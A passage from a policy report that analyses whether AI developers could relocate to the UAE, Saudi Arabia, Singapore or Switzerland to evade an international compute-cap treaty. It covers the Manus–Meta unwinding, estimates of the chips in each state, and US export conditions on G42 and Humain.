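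Anthropic stayed and fought the designation in American courts. When a federal appeals court ruled for the Pentagon in September by two votes to one, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Leicht had predicted this, reasoning that the administration knew Anthropic could not leave, so foreign offers would give it no extra leverage. If the offers attracted too much attention, the company would have to reject them publicly to avoid further retaliation.

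The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic was a fairly weak test of what a developer would do under an agreement, because Anthropic lost customers but could still train models. A company facing a ban on its main work would have much more reason to leave.

### Manus

Manus, a Chinese start-up, came closest to completing such a move. It builds AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks such as research with little human help. It isn't a frontier developer, and its agents run on other companies' models. It therefore had no large stock of chips or weights to take abroad, which should have made it easy to move.

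Engineers at Butterfly Effect, a Beijing company founded in 2022, built the early version of Manus, according to a legal analysis published by Chambers. A Singapore company also called Butterfly Effect followed in about 2023. In spring 2025 Manus raised $75 million in a round led by the American investor Benchmark, and that summer it moved its headquarters and most of its Chinese staff to Singapore. By December it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco. On 29 December it announced that it was joining Meta, for a price the press put at $2 billion or more.

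Formally, an American company had bought a Singaporean one, but China's commerce ministry said in January that it would assess whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on exports, data and investment. In March the authorities called the two founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to meetings in Beijing and then barred them from leaving the country, Quartz (2026) reported, citing Reuters. On 27 April China's planning agency prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to undo it.

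The order was a single sentence with no reasons, and the law allows no appeal. O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) describes the order as the first time China had used its security review of foreign investment to unwind a completed deal. The Chambers analysis reconstructs the likely reasoning. China's law covers foreign investment made "directly or indirectly" in the country. Much of the work on Manus had taken place in China, and the order referred to the Manus "project" rather than to a company. Officials could therefore treat the product, its technology and its team as one Chinese project that had merely changed its registration.

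Meta and Manus complied. In June, The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) reported that early backers, including the Chinese technology company Tencent, planned to buy Manus back for $2 billion. In August, Manus told users that it was separating from Meta and would delete some of their data. In October, it raised more than $500 million from mostly Chinese investors, at a reported valuation of $4 billion (Deutscher (2026), in *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation*).

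Manus's legal seat may also be returning to China. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) cites a report that the company was considering a joint venture incorporated in China, which would prepare it for a stock market listing in Hong Kong. *Manus完成新一轮融资 博裕投资、IDG资本领投* (可杨, 2026) already names the Beijing company as the parent.

Moving its legal seat to Singapore therefore did not free Manus from Beijing's control. But Beijing had allowed the move in 2025 and intervened only when an American company bought Manus. *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition is not a prohibition on AI*, a Chinese commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, makes the same distinction in its title. Staff in Singapore also kept working while their founders were stuck in China.

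The founders' presence in China probably mattered a great deal. If they had stayed in Singapore, Beijing could have put pressure only on Meta. It had the leverage to do so, because Chinese companies bought about $18 billion of advertising from Meta in 2024, but a developer in a haven might have no such customers to lose. Its founders would also know that going home for a meeting was risky.

### What a government can do about staff who leave

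The United States has fewer ways than China to keep people from leaving. It can arrest someone suspected of a crime or revoke a passport on national security grounds, but it has no general power to stop hundreds of researchers who have resigned from moving abroad. In 2023, former researchers from Meta and Google DeepMind founded Mistral, now France's leading AI developer, and the US government did not object. Redwood Research agrees that staff could probably emigrate, but thinks a mass departure would provoke a stronger reaction than the steady, small-scale departures to companies like Mistral.

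Researchers who left could not legally take their employer's secrets with them. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputers to benefit China. Those who took a copy of a model's weights could expect similar charges. Singapore and Switzerland have extradition treaties with the United States, but the UAE and Saudi Arabia do not.

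Washington could also forbid Americans from doing certain work abroad. In October 2022 it required US citizens and permanent residents to get a licence before helping some Chinese factories make advanced chips, and equipment companies pulled American staff out within days. A similar rule for AI would cover an American researcher in Abu Dhabi but not an Indian or Canadian colleague. Many of the researchers in American laboratories are foreigners.

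Nobody knows how many people a new frontier developer would need, but DeepSeek had roughly 200 when it trained R1.

Founders who obeyed the law could still build a new company on an existing model. The best models with freely downloadable weights, most of them Chinese, are only some months behind the leading closed ones. The founders could download one and continue training it, as the university in Abu Dhabi did with Qwen. Their knowledge of training methods would then be more useful than any files they had left behind. Redwood Research doubts that memorised expertise is enough to compete with American companies. It is probably right today, but this would matter less if an agreement had stopped those companies from advancing.

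The new company's main difficulty would be getting chips. Once an agreement took effect, it could not rent them from any company based in a country that had joined, and the manufacturers would probably refuse to sell to it. It would therefore need a host that already had its own chips.

### Building abroad before an agreement

A developer could avoid most of these obstacles by expanding abroad early. This is legal, and American developers are already doing it, mostly for commercial reasons. Examples include the research offices in Zurich and Singapore and the Abu Dhabi campus, which Washington supports.

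The Diffusion Rule would have limited this expansion. To deploy chips freely abroad under its special authorisation, an American company would have had to keep at least half of its AI compute in the United States and no more than 7% in any one country outside the group of close allies. The 7% limit would have applied to all four states. No general limit of this kind has replaced the rule.

Redwood Research expects that even a gradual departure would provoke a substantial backlash. It might if officials recognised it as a departure, but a new research office in Zurich or a contract for chips in Abu Dhabi looks like normal growth. A developer could also build a foreign branch that could later survive on its own before it had decided to leave.

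A branch that could continue alone would need people who had managed large training runs, a recent copy of the weights, and chips whose operator would ignore American orders. No branch in the four states is publicly known to have all of these. OpenAI's new laboratory in Singapore adapts finished models for customers, and the chips at Stargate UAE will be useful to OpenAI mostly while it remains on good terms with Washington. Leicht, who wants more of the industry in allied democracies, worries that a developer could have a large presence abroad and still do everything important in America. Leicht therefore suggests that hosts relax copyright and data protection rules enough for developers to train leading models there.

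Even a complete branch would legally belong to its parent. When an agreement took effect, the home state would order the parent to close the branch or stop its restricted work, and the branch could continue only if its local managers refused. A recent dispute at Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, suggests how this might go. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of key decisions at the company. Nexperia's Chinese arm then told its employees, with Beijing's support, that they could ignore instructions from the Netherlands. Headquarters responded by cutting off the Chinese factory's supply of silicon wafers, and the factory had to look for wafers in China.

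A rebellious branch in Abu Dhabi or Singapore would likewise need its host government to protect it, and some of its foreign staff would probably leave once they realised they might face prosecution at home. Those who stayed could hire researchers who had resigned elsewhere. Building a branch before the agreement and adding such recruits afterwards is the most plausible way for a developer to continue in one of the four states. Unlike Nexperia's factory, though, the branch would have no domestic supplier. It would have to train its models on whatever chips were already in the country and keep those chips running with spare parts it had stored.

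## What could be trained on the chips these states already have?

Nobody publishes a full count of the AI chips in any of the four states, so an estimate has to combine the world total with scattered reports about particular sites.

### A small share of the world's chips

Customs records are the best guide to where AI chips are located. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses them to estimate that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The four states share the remaining 18% with every other country.

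The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that this stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which would put it near 50 million by now. Sales have grown somewhat more slowly since 2024, at about 2.5-fold a year, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You). Forty million is a reasonable round figure for December 2026, so 400,000 H100-equivalents would be 1% of the world's stock.

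The UAE probably has well under 1% of the world's stock of AI chips today. Microsoft said in late 2025 that it had the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s there and a licence for 60,400 more. The A100 is an older chip, about a third as fast as the H100. G42 may buy far more than that, but by July 2026 it had received only a "first batch" of unknown size, according to Just Security. Another Abu Dhabi company, Aleria, is deploying 16,000 Nvidia chips, but some of them may not be in the UAE, because CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026) mentions a new American data centre in the same expansion. If all these chips had arrived, including all 35,000 that Washington approved for G42 in 2025, the total would be around 150,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.4% of the world's stock. The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE would raise that to about 1%.

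Saudi Arabia has less. Humain received some of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in December 2025 and is serving customers with chips from Nvidia's rival AMD, according to Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026). The number of chips from each company is not public. The batch approved for Humain would be about 0.2% of the world's stock if all of it had arrived. The 84 MW that Humain announced in October would hold about 27,000 more Nvidia chips, expected between late 2026 and 2027 according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026).

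Alps is the only large machine in Switzerland with a public chip count, and it has about 0.03% of the world's stock. Swiss companies are more important to the industry than this share suggests. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 positions and links firms headquartered in Switzerland to nine of them, but finds only one on Swiss territory.

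Singapore is the hardest to estimate. If a tenth of its 1,400 MW of data centres ran H100s, at about 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling, it would have 100,000 of them, but that share is a guess. CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) reported in November that Singapore is one of four South-East Asian countries facing tighter American limits on advanced chips, which may slow the growth of its stock.

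| State | Delivered | Approved or due soon | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Microsoft's chips, part of G42's batch, some of Aleria's 16,000 | Rest of G42's batch, 253,000 H100-equivalents at Stargate UAE | 5 GW campus |
| Saudi Arabia | Some Blackwells, some AMD chips | Rest of Humain's batch, first of 27,000 further Nvidia chips | More than 6 GW |
| Singapore | No public count | No public count | At least 300 MW of data centres of all kinds |
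| Switzerland | 10,752 chips in Alps, no count for companies | None known | Alps upgrade between 2028 and 2032 |

Some published rankings give the Gulf far more than this. In 2025 the Texas company TRG Datacenters ranked the UAE second in the world and Saudi Arabia third. The National (2025) reported that the company credited the UAE with 188,000 chips and 6.4 gigawatts of power, many times the power that all the country's data centres were using. The ranking almost certainly counts sites that do not exist yet. TRG Datacenters' *The World’s Top AI Superpowers in 2025* (2025) gives South Korea 5.1 million H100-equivalents and three gigawatts, exactly the figures for one planned Korean campus in a database that Epoch AI published that year.

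The UAE and Saudi Arabia could train more than they can now if they carried out their plans. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that countries outside the United States, China and Europe will have about 11% of the world's compute by 2030. The two Gulf states account for 8.5 of the nearly 24 gigawatts of large projects it lists for those countries. If their share of the compute matched their share of the projects, they would have about 4% of the world's total.

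### One batch of 35,000 chips

In November 2025 the United States allowed G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 Blackwell chips, subject to the conditions in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. 35,000 of these chips would fill a data centre of about 100 MW.

Nvidia rates a rack of 72 GB300s at 360 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the multiplications, which large training runs rarely use. Without it, the rack runs at half that speed, or 2.5 quadrillion operations per second per chip, about two and a half times the speed of an H100. Chips also sit idle for much of a training run while they wait for data or for each other, so 40% of full speed is a fair assumption.

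- The batch at full speed: 35,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 = 8.75 × 10^19 operations per second
- At 40% of full speed: 3.5 × 10^19 operations per second
- Time to reach 10^24 FLOP: 10^24 ÷ (3.5 × 10^19) ≈ 28,600 seconds, or about eight hours
- Total after 100 days: 3.5 × 10^19 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP

A developer could therefore start a run in the morning and exceed the draft treaty's cap by the evening. With 8-bit numbers, which these chips process twice as fast, it might take four hours. The draft sets a lower limit for further training of an existing model, which a developer would reach in 48 minutes.

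Whether 3 × 10^26 FLOP would produce a frontier model is much less certain. Developers no longer publish the size of their largest training runs. Most estimates put xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The batch of chips would need more than five months to repeat that run, which is now well over a year old.

Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which Epoch AI calls the world's largest AI data centre, may be a better comparison for late 2026. Its owner planned to install 550,000 Blackwell chips there, nearly 16 times the number in one batch. The table uses the same 40% for all the sites.

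| Chips | Status in early December 2026 | Time to 10^24 FLOP | FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alps, Switzerland | Running | 2.7 days | 3.7 × 10^25 |
| One batch of 35,000 GB300s | Partly delivered | 8 hours | 3.0 × 10^26 |
| Stargate UAE, first 200 MW | Due this month | 2.8 hours | 8.6 × 10^26 |
| Stargate UAE, full gigawatt | Forecast for January 2028 | 21 minutes | 6.8 × 10^27 |
| Colossus 2, at its planned size | Running, exact chip count uncertain | 30 minutes | 4.8 × 10^27 |

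Even Alps could perform more computation in 100 days than it took to train GPT-4, the best model of 2023, if all other scientists gave up their time on the machine. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP. But no system running in any of the four states today comes close to Colossus 2 in computing power.

These totals assume training from scratch. A developer that arrived with its model weights could use the whole 3 × 10^26 FLOP to improve them, so the batch of chips could still pose a risk even though it could not have produced the original model.

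### Who could switch them off

American companies control many of the chips in Abu Dhabi. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Some of that compute is outside the United States. If the United States joined an agreement, Microsoft would have to refuse restricted work on its chips in the UAE. OpenAI and Oracle would have to do the same at the first gigawatt of Stargate UAE, which they are due to operate.

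The batches of chips for G42 and Humain matter to a haven out of proportion to their size, because companies close to the two governments would own and run the chips. There would be no American operator to restrict how a ruler used them. That could change in the UAE, where officials have reportedly promised that G42 will become majority American-owned.

An American operator could lock a customer out within minutes, but it would struggle to disable the hardware. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips contain no kill switch. A host that seized a site would have to replace the passwords and management software and find engineers to run it, which might take weeks or months. It would also have to take the chips away from existing users, including its own ministries.

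### How long the chips would last

Without replacements, the stock of chips would shrink slowly. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faulty chips or chip memory interrupted the run roughly 200 times in 54 days. If every fault had been permanent, Meta would have lost 8 or 9% of its chips in a year at that rate. At 9% a year, a batch of 35,000 would have about 26,000 working chips after three years. Networking parts and cooling pumps fail too, but a developer could strip some machines to repair others.

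Without an agreement, a fixed stock of chips also falls behind because everyone else keeps buying more. At the recent growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, a batch that is 0.2% of the world's compute now would be 0.02% in two years. This would matter less under an agreement, because the parties could use new chips only to run existing models, not for larger training runs.

### Better methods

The haven's researchers could also train more capable models on the same chips by improving their methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. After a year at that rate, a 100-day run on one batch would be equivalent to using 9 × 10^26 FLOP with today's methods. In a little under three years, it would match a 100-day run on Colossus 2 with today's methods, even if 9% of the batch's chips failed each year.

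More recent work suggests that the gains depend on scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tested the main inventions behind an earlier estimate that training had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They could account for a gain of about 7,000-fold in large models but less than 100-fold in small ones, mostly because the advantage of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, over its predecessor grows with compute. These gains work out to about 2.2-fold a year for large models and at most 1.5-fold for small ones. A run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP is large by the standards of that period, so the higher rate is probably the better guide. At that rate, the batch would need about four years to match Colossus 2.

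Both figures may overstate what a haven could achieve. Thousands of researchers at many companies produced the past gains, using a great deal of compute for experiments. A few hundred people with 35,000 chips would presumably find improvements more slowly, and each experiment would take chips away from the main training run. If the agreement restricted research, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does, they also could not count on reading about other people's discoveries.

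### How much warning the parties would have

Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, to match the fastest construction of a frontier data centre. This is short for a treaty. Only 28% of the 86 international agreements in a comparison that Finke cites have notice periods of four months or less. Finke also suggests that if a non-party had a realistic chance of overtaking the parties, this might count as a fundamental change of circumstances, which can justify leaving a treaty even if it has no withdrawal clause.

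The four-month figure comes from a scenario in which a non-party buys enough chips for a training run at the cap. The scenario deliberately assumes weak monitoring, with the parties unable to reliably prevent or predict such purchases or to halt anyone else's chips remotely. Finke accepts that large-scale monitoring of compute might let the parties prevent or predict the purchases. The scenario also assumes that construction does not get faster.

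These assumptions look too pessimistic for a gigawatt site. Epoch AI tracks Stargate UAE with satellite images, and governments have better ones. Before the war, the UAE needed about 22 months to connect even 100 MW, so the parties would probably detect a large site long before it opened.

Smaller numbers of chips are much easier to miss. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI puts the total through 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That central estimate is equivalent to more than seven batches of 35,000 GB300s. Smuggling does leave traces in trade records: China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in those two years, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. But Epoch AI published that comparison in September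 2026, long after the chips had arrived.

The UAE may spread out its campus, though Stan (2026) notes in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* that Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the plan. Spreading out a site would make it harder to watch and also harder to use. Developers can train one model across several sites, but they need very fast links between the sites and lose some efficiency.

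Finke's figure of four months also assumes that the non-party still has to build a site. A haven that took over a finished one could start training as soon as it controlled the machines. Any site in the table would exceed a cap of 10^24 FLOP within three days, so no practical notice period would help. Finke's cap is much higher, at one data centre's contribution to a frontier run. If that means 100 days on Colossus 2, the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE would take about a year and a half to reach it. The full gigawatt would take about 70 days, so a party that gave notice on the first day of the run would still be bound by the cap when the run ended.

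## What conditions has the United States put on chips for the Gulf?

Almost every advanced AI chip in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh got there with American permission. Since 2023 the US government has attached conditions to that permission, and the results give some idea of what a government that controls the chip supply can get from a small, rich state. The United States got a lot from the UAE at first, but in July 2026 it dropped the licence requirement for the UAE's largest buyers.

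### Licences and the break with Huawei

The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later it extended the restrictions to other countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Officials worried that China might get the chips through intermediaries, according to Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025). Hogan Lovells, a law firm, writes in *US intensifies export control restrictions on semiconductor and supercomputing activities* that the US Bureau of Industry and Security thought the added countries posed security and diversion risks.

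The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) required a licence for chip sales to the Gulf rather than banning them, so the bureau could refuse a sale, delay it or attach conditions. Nvidia's chips need a licence even though most are made in Taiwan, because American export rules also cover foreign products made with American technology.

The United States first wanted G42 to break with China. G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. The company had bought servers and other data centre equipment from Huawei, which the United States had blacklisted. In December 2023 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company would phase out purchases of Huawei hardware, Fortune (2023) reported.

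Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024 and took a seat on its board. By then G42 had removed its Huawei equipment and moved work onto Microsoft's cloud, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* (2026). Microsoft said the deal was backed by a binding agreement with the US and UAE governments, the first of its kind. Microsoft also gained the right to audit how G42 used the technology.

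In return, Washington mostly gave the UAE goodwill. In September 2024 the United States named the UAE a Major Defense Partner, and the two governments reached an agreement on AI cooperation, which CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* describes as the outcome of a meeting between their presidents. Microsoft could bring some chips into the country for data centres it ran itself, but G42 still could not buy the best chips freely.

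G42's break with China may have been less complete than it looked. In May 2025 Fortune reported that some Pentagon officials doubted G42 would ever fully separate from China. *American National Security for Sale*, a report critical of the Trump administration by Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee, points out that G42's Chinese investments went to another Abu Dhabi firm, Lunate. It also cites press reports that US intelligence had linked technology from G42 to improvements in Chinese missiles. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official responsible for economic affairs, told Congress in February 2026 that to the best of his knowledge the ties were gone. Both accounts could be partly true, because a condition imposed on G42 did not bind Abu Dhabi's other state-linked companies.

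### A promise of 500,000 chips a year

In January 2025 the Biden administration's Diffusion Rule gave the UAE and Saudi Arabia the same basic quota that Switzerland objected to, about 50,000 H100s over three years. The Trump administration announced on 13 May, on the eve of the president's visit to the Gulf, that it would withdraw the rule. That removed the quota, but as Just Security points out, earlier rules still required a government licence for every chip sale to the two countries.

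The visit also produced an outline agreement with the UAE. According to Senate Banking Democrats, it would let the country import 500,000 advanced chips a year, of which G42 would get a fifth. The other 400,000 would presumably go to American companies with data centres there. The UAE in turn promised to match the AI infrastructure it builds at home with investment in American data centres. It had separately pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States.

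These numbers were far larger than anything the Diffusion Rule had allowed. If G42's 100,000 chips a year were GB300s, the company would receive the equivalent of about 250,000 H100s each year, five times what the basic quota allowed the whole country over three years.

But 500,000 was a ceiling, and the United States issued licences slowly. The first went to American operators such as Oracle in autumn 2025, only after the Commerce Department had reportedly pressed the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) reported in October that G42 was not among the recipients. A G42 spokesperson replied that the company had the safeguards to own the chips as well as house them securely.

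Ownership was the important part because a company whose chairman helps govern the UAE, rather than an American operator, would control the chips.

On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department also allowed G42 to own chips, approving up to 35,000 GB300s each for G42 and Humain. That was just over a third of G42's yearly share under the May outline, and about 6% of the 600,000 chips over three years that Humain announced in a press release.

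The detailed terms of these approvals are not public. U.S. Department of Commerce officials called them "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and said that BIS would monitor compliance continuously. In January 2026, the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* raised the idea of publishing the requirements as part of a clearer roadmap for exports to the Gulf.

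G42 announced that it would run the chips inside its Regulated Technology Environment, a set of technical and compliance controls it had developed under BIS guidelines. Peng also promised that G42 would keep building as much in the United States as it built at home. That promise helps explain why G42 had more computing capacity in the United States than at home by March 2026.

### Monitoring G42's data centres

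In February 2026 Helberg told Congress that G42 had made a further concession by agreeing to build a "common operating picture", a military term for a display that several organisations share. TNW reports that the display would let American officials confirm that nobody was using G42's clusters in the UAE in breach of export rules. Helberg called the arrangement unprecedented and thought it might spread to other members of Pax Silica, a State Department coalition for securing the AI supply chain.

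The system was less advanced than this suggested. American and Emirati officials met on 26 March, and the State Department said in its summary that G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" the shared display, according to Bloomberg Law's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). But the Regulated Technology Environment was already operating. The Americans reaffirmed that the UAE would keep getting chips, "with demonstrable security compliance".

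All these measures were meant to keep chips and computing time away from China. No published condition limited what G42 itself could train on its chips, or which customers outside China it could train for, and a developer planning restricted work would need a host with that freedom.

### The rule of July 2026

BIS sorts countries into lettered groups, and a country's group determines which goods need a licence. Until July 2026 the UAE was in groups D:3 and D:4, for countries where the United States worries about chemical and biological weapons and about missiles. On 10 July BIS moved it from both to group A:5, alongside South Korea, India and many European states. Ata (2026) noted in *Major US boost for UAE* that no Arab country had held that status before.

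The rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, is narrower than the announcement. Removing the UAE from country group D:4 would by itself have let every ordinary Emirati buyer get chips without a licence, because BIS had been enforcing the licence requirement only for certain D groups and for companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries. BIS therefore added a provision keeping the requirement for the UAE, then exempted buyers on a list.

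The rule also makes some of them eligible for an exception called Strategic Trade Authorization (STA). Under STA, exporters can ship certain military items, satellites and other sensitive goods without an individual licence if they keep records and meet other conditions.

| Buyer in the UAE | AI chips | Goods under STA | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence | Yes | None |
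| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence | Yes | None |
| G42 and its cloud company Core42 | No licence | No | 6 April 2027 |
| MGX | Licence, with favourable review | No | None |
| Everyone else, including other state-owned companies | Licence | No | None |

Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) likewise notes that, under STA, the country's new status makes better treatment possible, but only for those on the list. An exemption applies only if the final recipient and all end users of the goods have approval. A newly arrived developer would not have these approvals, so it would need a licence to import its own chips. Anthropic, for example, is not on the list.

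A company can apply to BIS to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Defense Department has no formal role in the decision, although its officials had been among G42's main sceptics.

G42's position has improved but is not secure. For nearly nine months, it can buy as many chips as Nvidia will sell it, without a licence or quota. Its approval and Core42's will expire automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS extends them. If the two have not become American companies by then, they will have to apply for approval like anyone else. They therefore have a strong reason to take delivery of as many chips as possible before April, though the number they have received since July is not public.

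The exemption for government agencies may matter more in the long run, since it has no end date and no limit on quantity. A ruler who wanted to host restricted work could have a ministry buy the chips. State-owned corporations, contractors and grantees do not qualify, but it is unclear whether the exemption covers bodies such as the Technology Innovation Institute, which trained Falcon and belongs to the emirate of Abu Dhabi.

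Approved buyers on the list are still subject to part 744 of the export rules, which restricts particular uses and users of American goods, such as work on weapons of mass destruction. BIS also keeps an export control officer in the UAE.

### Will G42 become an American company?

A few days after the rule came out, the Wall Street Journal reported that G42 was considering selling some of its shares to American investors, according to the Dubai daily Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). On 4 September, Eastmoney's *阿布扎比G42据悉考虑引入美国控股股东 以确保获得先进AI芯片* (2026) carried a report that G42 was in early talks about bringing in an American company as majority shareholder. The company was also considering setting up a new entity in the United States, but had made no final decision.

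TNW attributes the report to Bloomberg's unnamed sources and adds that G42 would not comment on confidential discussions. No sale seems to have followed by early December, four months before the deadline.

G42 already has American shareholders, including Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake, along with Abu Dhabi's Mubadala. The rule does not define what would make G42 an American company. Just Security notes that Emirati officials reportedly promised that Americans would own most of it, but a friendly administration might accept a new American headquarters with much the same owners.

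If the United States were party to an international agreement and American shareholders really controlled G42, the US government could order them to keep the company out of restricted work, and they would have assets in the United States to lose if they refused. If G42 had only moved its headquarters on paper, the people running its data centres would still answer to Sheikh Tahnoon. In either case, the machines would remain in Abu Dhabi, where the government could take them over.

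### Critics of the upgrade

Just Security's contributors describe the July rule as a great concession for very little. They found no new security commitment from the UAE and no visible concession over its relations with China or Russia. The United States gave up its right to approve each sale and the conditions attached to its licences. The contributors expect this to make model weights in the Gulf harder to protect from theft, because American officials will see less of what happens there and have less legal power to intervene. They also fear that the UAE will gain more influence over American AI policy.

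Other critics focus on a business deal with President Trump's family. Senate Banking Democrats say that four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, an entity linked to Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, for $500 million. At least $187 million reportedly went to Trump family entities up front, and at least $31 million to the family of Steve Witkoff, the president's envoy to the Middle East. Peng and G42's general counsel then joined World Liberty's board.

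MGX, which Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs, later used World Liberty's digital currency, USD1, for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. According to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), BIS says in one sentence of the July rule that it intends to review MGX's licence applications favourably. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, called for the Secretary of Commerce to testify about the rule.

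Senate Banking Democrats list ten decisions since January 2025 that benefited the UAE, including the end of the Diffusion Rule and the approval of G42's 35,000 chips. When Democrats raised the World Liberty purchase at the February 2026 hearing, Helberg answered that it had gained the UAE nothing extra, because the administration wants to export AI chips anyway. TNW notes that nobody has made a finding of improper conduct.

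The timing alone does not show whether the World Liberty purchase influenced US chip policy. Withdrawing the Diffusion Rule helped more than a hundred countries, and American companies and allied governments had been protesting against it. Humain had no part in the purchase but got the same number of chips as G42 on the same day. Any benefit from the purchase came slowly, since only a first batch of chips had reached G42 by July 2026. The July rule is harder to explain as general policy, because only the UAE received the upgrade and the rule promises favourable review for one named investment firm, which is unusual in an export regulation.

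### The case for the upgrade

In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says it eased the controls because the UAE is a Major Defense Partner, supported Operation Epic Fury (the American name for the campaign against Iran), and is committed to preventing the diversion and misuse of American technology. BIS also cites the UAE's reaffirmed promise to invest in American data centres. According to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026), the rule adds that the UAE is America's largest trading partner in the Middle East and has investments in the United States worth more than $1 trillion.

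Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, argues that the upgrade will strengthen AI security and that some of the commentary about it has been inaccurate (Combs (2026), in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). The text of the upgrade supports his second claim, since press coverage sometimes suggested that the whole country could now buy chips without a licence, but most Emirati companies still need one.

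The case for the Gulf partnerships is also strategic. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that they tie the region's digital infrastructure to American rather than Chinese technology, open markets for American chips and cloud services, and bring Gulf capital into American AI. They might also let the United States build its preferred safeguards into the infrastructure. The Middle East Institute describes the contest with China as a "compute marathon" in which the side with more total capacity will lead, so in its view every American-aligned data centre abroad helps.

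If the main aim is to keep Gulf states from buying Chinese chips, generous terms make sense, because strict ones might push customers towards Huawei. But the same reasoning weakens any US threat to withhold chips, since carrying it out would drive the customer to China. An agreement that included both the United States and China would largely remove this problem, because neither would then want to supply chips to a state hosting AI developers outside the agreement.

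### Closing the gap for Chinese customers

One of the critics' objections has lost some of its force. In August Just Security warned that the July rule had removed the limits on Chinese companies renting G42's chips, because those limits existed only as conditions in G42's licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires a licence for chips in any data centre in the world that supplies a significant amount of computing to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. Because BIS put this requirement in part 744, G42's place on the July list should not exempt the company from it.

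The threshold is 12 million TPP at one data centre or a group of linked ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Running at half their peak speed, 760 H100s would take about a month to reach 10^24 FLOP, the cap in the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted. BIS set the threshold with only China in mind, but a strict agreement would also have to address rented computing on this scale.

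The rule covers changes of use as well as new sales. If a data centre starts renting to Chinese companies years after its chips arrive, whoever owns or operates it must get a licence. Sites that were already doing so need one within 90 days or face future export restrictions. A future agreement could apply the same requirement to rentals to any developer doing restricted work. For now, an American or European developer could rent the same chips from G42 without triggering the rule.

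BIS also said that it might restrict exports to the United States from countries that tolerate evasion, require new chip licences for them or lower their export control status. The July upgrade therefore also gives the UAE a reason to prevent evasion, because it could lose its higher status.

### Saudi Arabia

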